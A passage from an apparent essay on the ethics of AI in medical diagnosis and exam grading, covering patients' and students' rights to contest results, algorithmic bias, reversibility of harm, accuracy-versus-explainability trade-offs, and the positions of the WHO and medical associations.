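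Ploug and Holm now put more weight on a right to a second opinion, which lets patients challenge a particular result without giving up the benefits of AI. They think an independent AI system could provide it. Suppose two programs each miss 13% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same case only 1.7% of the time. But programs trained on the same photographs may miss many of the same cases, and a second opinion would then do little more than reassure patients.

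According to *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020), a patient needs information about the system to contest a result, including how it uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how staff and software divide the work. A hospital could supply all of this without being able to explain the individual diagnosis.

Students can contest a mark more easily, because the script still exists. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an instructor reviewed each AI grade before it counted, and all 60 students had an unconditional right to ask the instructor for a regrade. That right would be much harder to honor in a state testing system, as the surge in rescoring requests in Texas suggests. Rerunning the software would take less work, but it would not satisfy German law, which requires the examiners themselves to reconsider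 a grade after a substantiated objection.

### Fairness

A system can perform well on average and still make most of its errors on one group. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health spending and used that as a measure of how ill they were. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

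Accurate predictions of spending could still cause this harm, because spending was the wrong thing to predict. GRADE, the Texas admissions program, had a similar flaw because its target was the committee's past decisions. Checking such a program only against its target will not reveal the problem.

A later paper, *“Just” accuracy?*, argues against London that a fair allocation of medical resources requires explanations. The argument is stronger for allocation than for diagnosis, since a patient who loses a place to someone else can reasonably ask why. In a 2025 commentary described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug and other researchers call for individual rights to an explanation and a second opinion, because patients differ in how much they care about accuracy and bias.

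A rule that errors must be equal across groups is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people. The disease affects 20% of one group and 5% of the other.

| | Group with 20% ill | Group with 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Flagged people who are ill | 69% | 32% |

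The test makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but a positive result is far less likely to be correct in the second. Raising the threshold for that group would make its positive results more reliable, but the test would then miss more of the group's ill people. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters more, and that depends on what happens to people after a positive result.

Human decisions need the same scrutiny. Nagl reports that grades in German state law exams differ by gender and by the origin of a candidate's name. A biased AI grader may still be an improvement on biased examiners, but establishing this requires comparing their results for each group.

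### Reversibility

The reversibility test requires stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo. Utah's choice of mild acne for its first AI-issued prescriptions follows the same reasoning, as does the FDA's idea of grading software partly by the consequences of a wrong output.

By the rule of three, 300 cases without harm exclude only harm rates above about 1 in 100. That might be enough for prescribing a cream whose worst likely effect is a rash, but not for a decision that could leave someone blind.

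Withdrawing life support is among the least reversible medical decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers using AI to predict whether further treatment could help. A more accurate prediction could spare some patients pointless suffering and keep others alive. But families often dispute these decisions because doctors have not been open about the patient's prospects or the reason for stopping, and a black-box prediction could make that worse. The predictions are also hard to test, because if doctors stop treatment when the software predicts death, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct even if it was wrong.

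An exam grade is formally reversible, but the 2020 A-level results showed that a student can lose a university place before anyone corrects the grade. The speed of an appeal therefore matters as well as the right to one.

The delay this test causes can also do irreversible harm, because people may permanently lose their sight while regulators wait for better evidence.

### When the tests conflict

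Suppose a black-box program is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases and an interpretable one in 8%. The interpretable program makes 300 more errors. Using it leads to no more errors overall only if the people using it correct at least 300 more errors than they would with the black box, after subtracting any they add. Otherwise, the hospital is accepting more misdiagnoses in exchange for explanations. Some patients might accept that trade-off, but a hospital should not make it without telling them.

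The performance test can also support the argument that withholding AI is harmful. If a system is better than the care people now get, those denied it suffer avoidable injuries, even though nobody can identify them individually. Ploug and Holm outline a patient's right to be offered AI diagnosis even when nobody can explain the diagnosis as a physician would. The argument is strong where the alternative is no care, but weaker where the evidence that AI is better consists of benchmark scores or a study by the system's maker.

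How long a fault would go unnoticed also matters. Suppose a one-year trial would settle whether a screening program works, but launching the program everywhere now would rule out the trial. Experts give the program an 80% chance of preventing 300 cases of blindness a year and a 20% chance of causing 500. Waiting for the trial would leave an average of 240 cases unprevented (0.8 × 300). Launching now would cause an average of 100 cases (0.2 × 500) for every year before someone discovered the fault, so it is better only if that would take less than 2.4 years. An insulin pump's errors show up within hours, while those of a program that discharges patients with skin lesions may go unnoticed for years. Where there are too few machines for everyone, a health service can avoid part of the dilemma by allocating them by lottery and comparing the results.

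### What the WHO and medical associations require

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health holds that people should remain in control of medical decisions, and its principles also include explainability, accountability and equity. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) is more specific but less consistent. It defines "physician-in-the-loop" as a licensed physician reviewing all AI outputs before they affect care, yet its preamble accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" if humans remain accountable. IDx-DR is compatible with the preamble but doesn't meet the definition, so both supporters and opponents of autonomous screening could cite the statement.

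On several tests the statement takes a middle position. It requires more explanation as risk and autonomy increase, but allows unexplained systems in life-and-death decisions with extra safeguards. Patients may refuse AI "where feasible" and dispute AI recommendations, including those that insurers use to decide coverage.

The World Medical Association's position on responsibility is harder to defend. It wants developers and hospitals to share liability, yet says that physicians must always have final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. With an autonomous system, doctors would have to answer for results they never saw, which is the injustice Matthias described. The American Medical Association's policy avoids this by making developers liable for the failures of autonomous systems.

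In 2026 the World Medical Association and organisations of dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists told the WHO's annual assembly that AI must support the relationship between patients and health professionals, not replace it. This is a reasonable safeguard for patients who already have a doctor, but it offers much less to someone in a district without a pathologist, whose only alternative to the software's diagnosis is no diagnosis.
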